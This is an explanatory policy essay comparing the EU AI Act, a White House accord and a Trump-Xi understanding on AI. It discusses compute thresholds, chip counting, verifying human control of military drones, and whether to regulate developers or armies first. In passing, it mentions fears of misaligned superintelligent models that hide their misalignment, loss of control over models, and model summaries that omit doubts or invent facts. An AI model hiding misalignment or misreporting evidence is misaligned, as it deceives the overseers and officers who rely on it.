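The European Union's AI Act goes much further than the White House accord. It has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can demand documents, examine the model itself and order the developer to withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

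The EU AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and governments did not want the EU inspecting their weapons. A model on public sale must still meet the rules even if an army also buys it. A special version for an intelligence agency, like Claude Gov in the United States, could be exempt, though lawyers may disagree about how far the exemption covers the general model it is based on. The Act treats software that sorts job applications as high-risk but does not cover software that ranks bombing targets.

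The table scores the accord, the EU's rules and the Shenzhen understanding. The marks, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (strong), are rough judgements.

| | White House accord | EU rules for general-purpose models | Trump-Xi understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | 1: six American companies, by choice | 2: all developers that offer such models in the EU | 0: two governments, only one of which has described the commitment |
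| What can be counted | 1: auditors hired, board meetings held | 2: computing used in training, incidents reported | 0: nothing so far |
| Who checks | 1: an auditor whom the company chooses | 2: the European Commission | 0: each side's spies |
| Penalty | 0: none in the text | 2: fines and withdrawal from the market | 0: none |

The rules for developers do better in every row, partly because a company has a government above it and a great power does not. In agreements between great powers, the penalty for breaking a rule is that the rival is then free to break it too. That penalty works only if the rival can detect the violation.

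### Counting chips and checking human control

An inspector who knows how many chips a building contains can calculate the most they could have computed, whatever software they ran. For example, 1,000 H100s can do at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in thirty days. They would need almost four months at full speed to reach the EU's threshold, and in practice much longer, because chips rarely run at full speed. The inspector could therefore rule out a large training run even without learning what the chips were computing.

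Promises about human control have no such physical limit. Two physically identical drones may differ only in a single line of a settings file, which makes one wait for a pilot to confirm the target and lets the other attack by itself. A technician can change that line in seconds after the inspectors have left, and neither a satellite photograph nor an examination of the drone's body would reveal the change.

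Armed forces could keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each strike and when. These would help a domestic inquiry, but no general would give a rival records of how his staff choose targets. The records would also show only that someone approved a strike, not how carefully they checked the target. One officer checking all of the 1,000 or so targets on the first day of the Iran war would have had about 86 seconds for each, even working all 24 hours, and ten officers sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes for each. People approved the strike on the school in Minab, so it would have satisfied any of Bessent's three versions of the rule.

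A better rule would limit how many targets one person may approve in an hour, or require a recent photograph of each target. Commanders could check compliance and a parliament could audit it, even if a foreign rival could do neither.

Counting chips may become less useful. Suppose a model with a worrying ability now takes 10,000 H100s one month to train. If better methods make training three times as efficient each year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, a developer could train an equally good model in the same time with about 1,100 chips two years from now and about 370 a year later. The 10,000 chips draw roughly 14 megawatts of electricity and would be hard to hide. The 370 would draw about half a megawatt, which would hardly stand out in a business park. They would also have about half the computing power at which November's chip rule starts to require a licence for Chinese customers. Distillation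 further reduces the number of chips needed.

Fixed thresholds like the EU's would therefore let through more and more models that would once have caused alarm, although the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The most capable model of any year will probably still need a very large data centre, so counting chips should remain useful against a secret attempt to build superintelligence, which people who hold the frontier view fear most. It will be much less useful for controlling models that are merely good enough for an army.

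### Which should governments regulate first?

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues for binding rules on developers. He wants to slow the race while models are near human level, so that companies have time to test them and check their work. Without that time, he thinks, developers will more likely than not build superintelligent machines that are misaligned and can hide it. It is also practical to begin with developers, because they are few, they depend on chips that governments can count, and the theft of a model or the loss of control over it would start with them.

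This approach would miss many weapons. The guidance software in a Ukrainian drone needs no frontier model, and a rule for OpenAI or Google would not affect it. A slowdown in one country would help its rival unless the rival slowed down too. Wiblin suggests that stronger export controls would give Washington leverage for an AI treaty with China, but they could equally make Beijing less willing to talk. Washington issued November's chip rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

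People who would begin with armed forces can point out that military AI is already killing people, while superintelligence is a forecast. A president can give the armed forces orders immediately, without a new law or any company's consent. Governments have also limited dangerous behaviour without limiting weapons. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which their warships stopped making certain threatening manoeuvres near each other. Both navies kept growing, and the agreement worked reasonably well because each captain could see what the other ship did.

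AI rules of the same kind would have to concern visible behaviour. The two countries could announce exercises with drone swarms in advance, keep uncrewed aircraft a set distance from each other's ships, and use the incident channel whenever one comes too close. These rules would not prove that a human is in control, but they would reduce the chance that two automated forces meet by surprise. They would not address the risk from a dangerous model in a developer's data centre.

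Some people conclude that rules for AI developers and rules for armed forces can't work without each other. Armed forces can undermine rules for developers by demanding exemptions, as the EU's member states did, or by refusing to buy from a company that sets its own restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. Rules for armed forces also depend on the developers. An officer who approves a strike usually relies on a model's summary of the evidence, and if the summary leaves out a doubt or includes an invented fact, the officer's approval means little. The accord's auditors, who are supposed to check whether controls on a model's behaviour work, would therefore also protect human control of weapons.

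The conclusion is too strong if "work" means doing any good at all. An auditor who stops a developer's agents from breaking into hospitals does something useful whatever armies do, and the 1972 agreement made the sea safer while both sides kept building missiles. The conclusion is more convincing for a treaty that slows the development of superintelligence. No government would keep to such a treaty if it thought its rival's armed forces were running a secret project, and the treaty would have to cover military data centres, which the EU's rules leave out.

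Congress could begin regulating military AI and AI developers at the same time. Senator Mark Kelly, who sits on the Armed Services Committee, introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the use of military AI, but neither has passed. A separate law on AI developers would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to survive a veto by Trump. By Wiblin's count, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives after November's elections, so they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin points out that the annual defence bill is much harder to veto, and it could include both Kelly's rules and a legal duty for developers to hire an outside auditor. Trump says he accepts "reasonable" rules, though not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". The law would not bind China, but American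 negotiators could offer Beijing a written rule in exchange for a similar one. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
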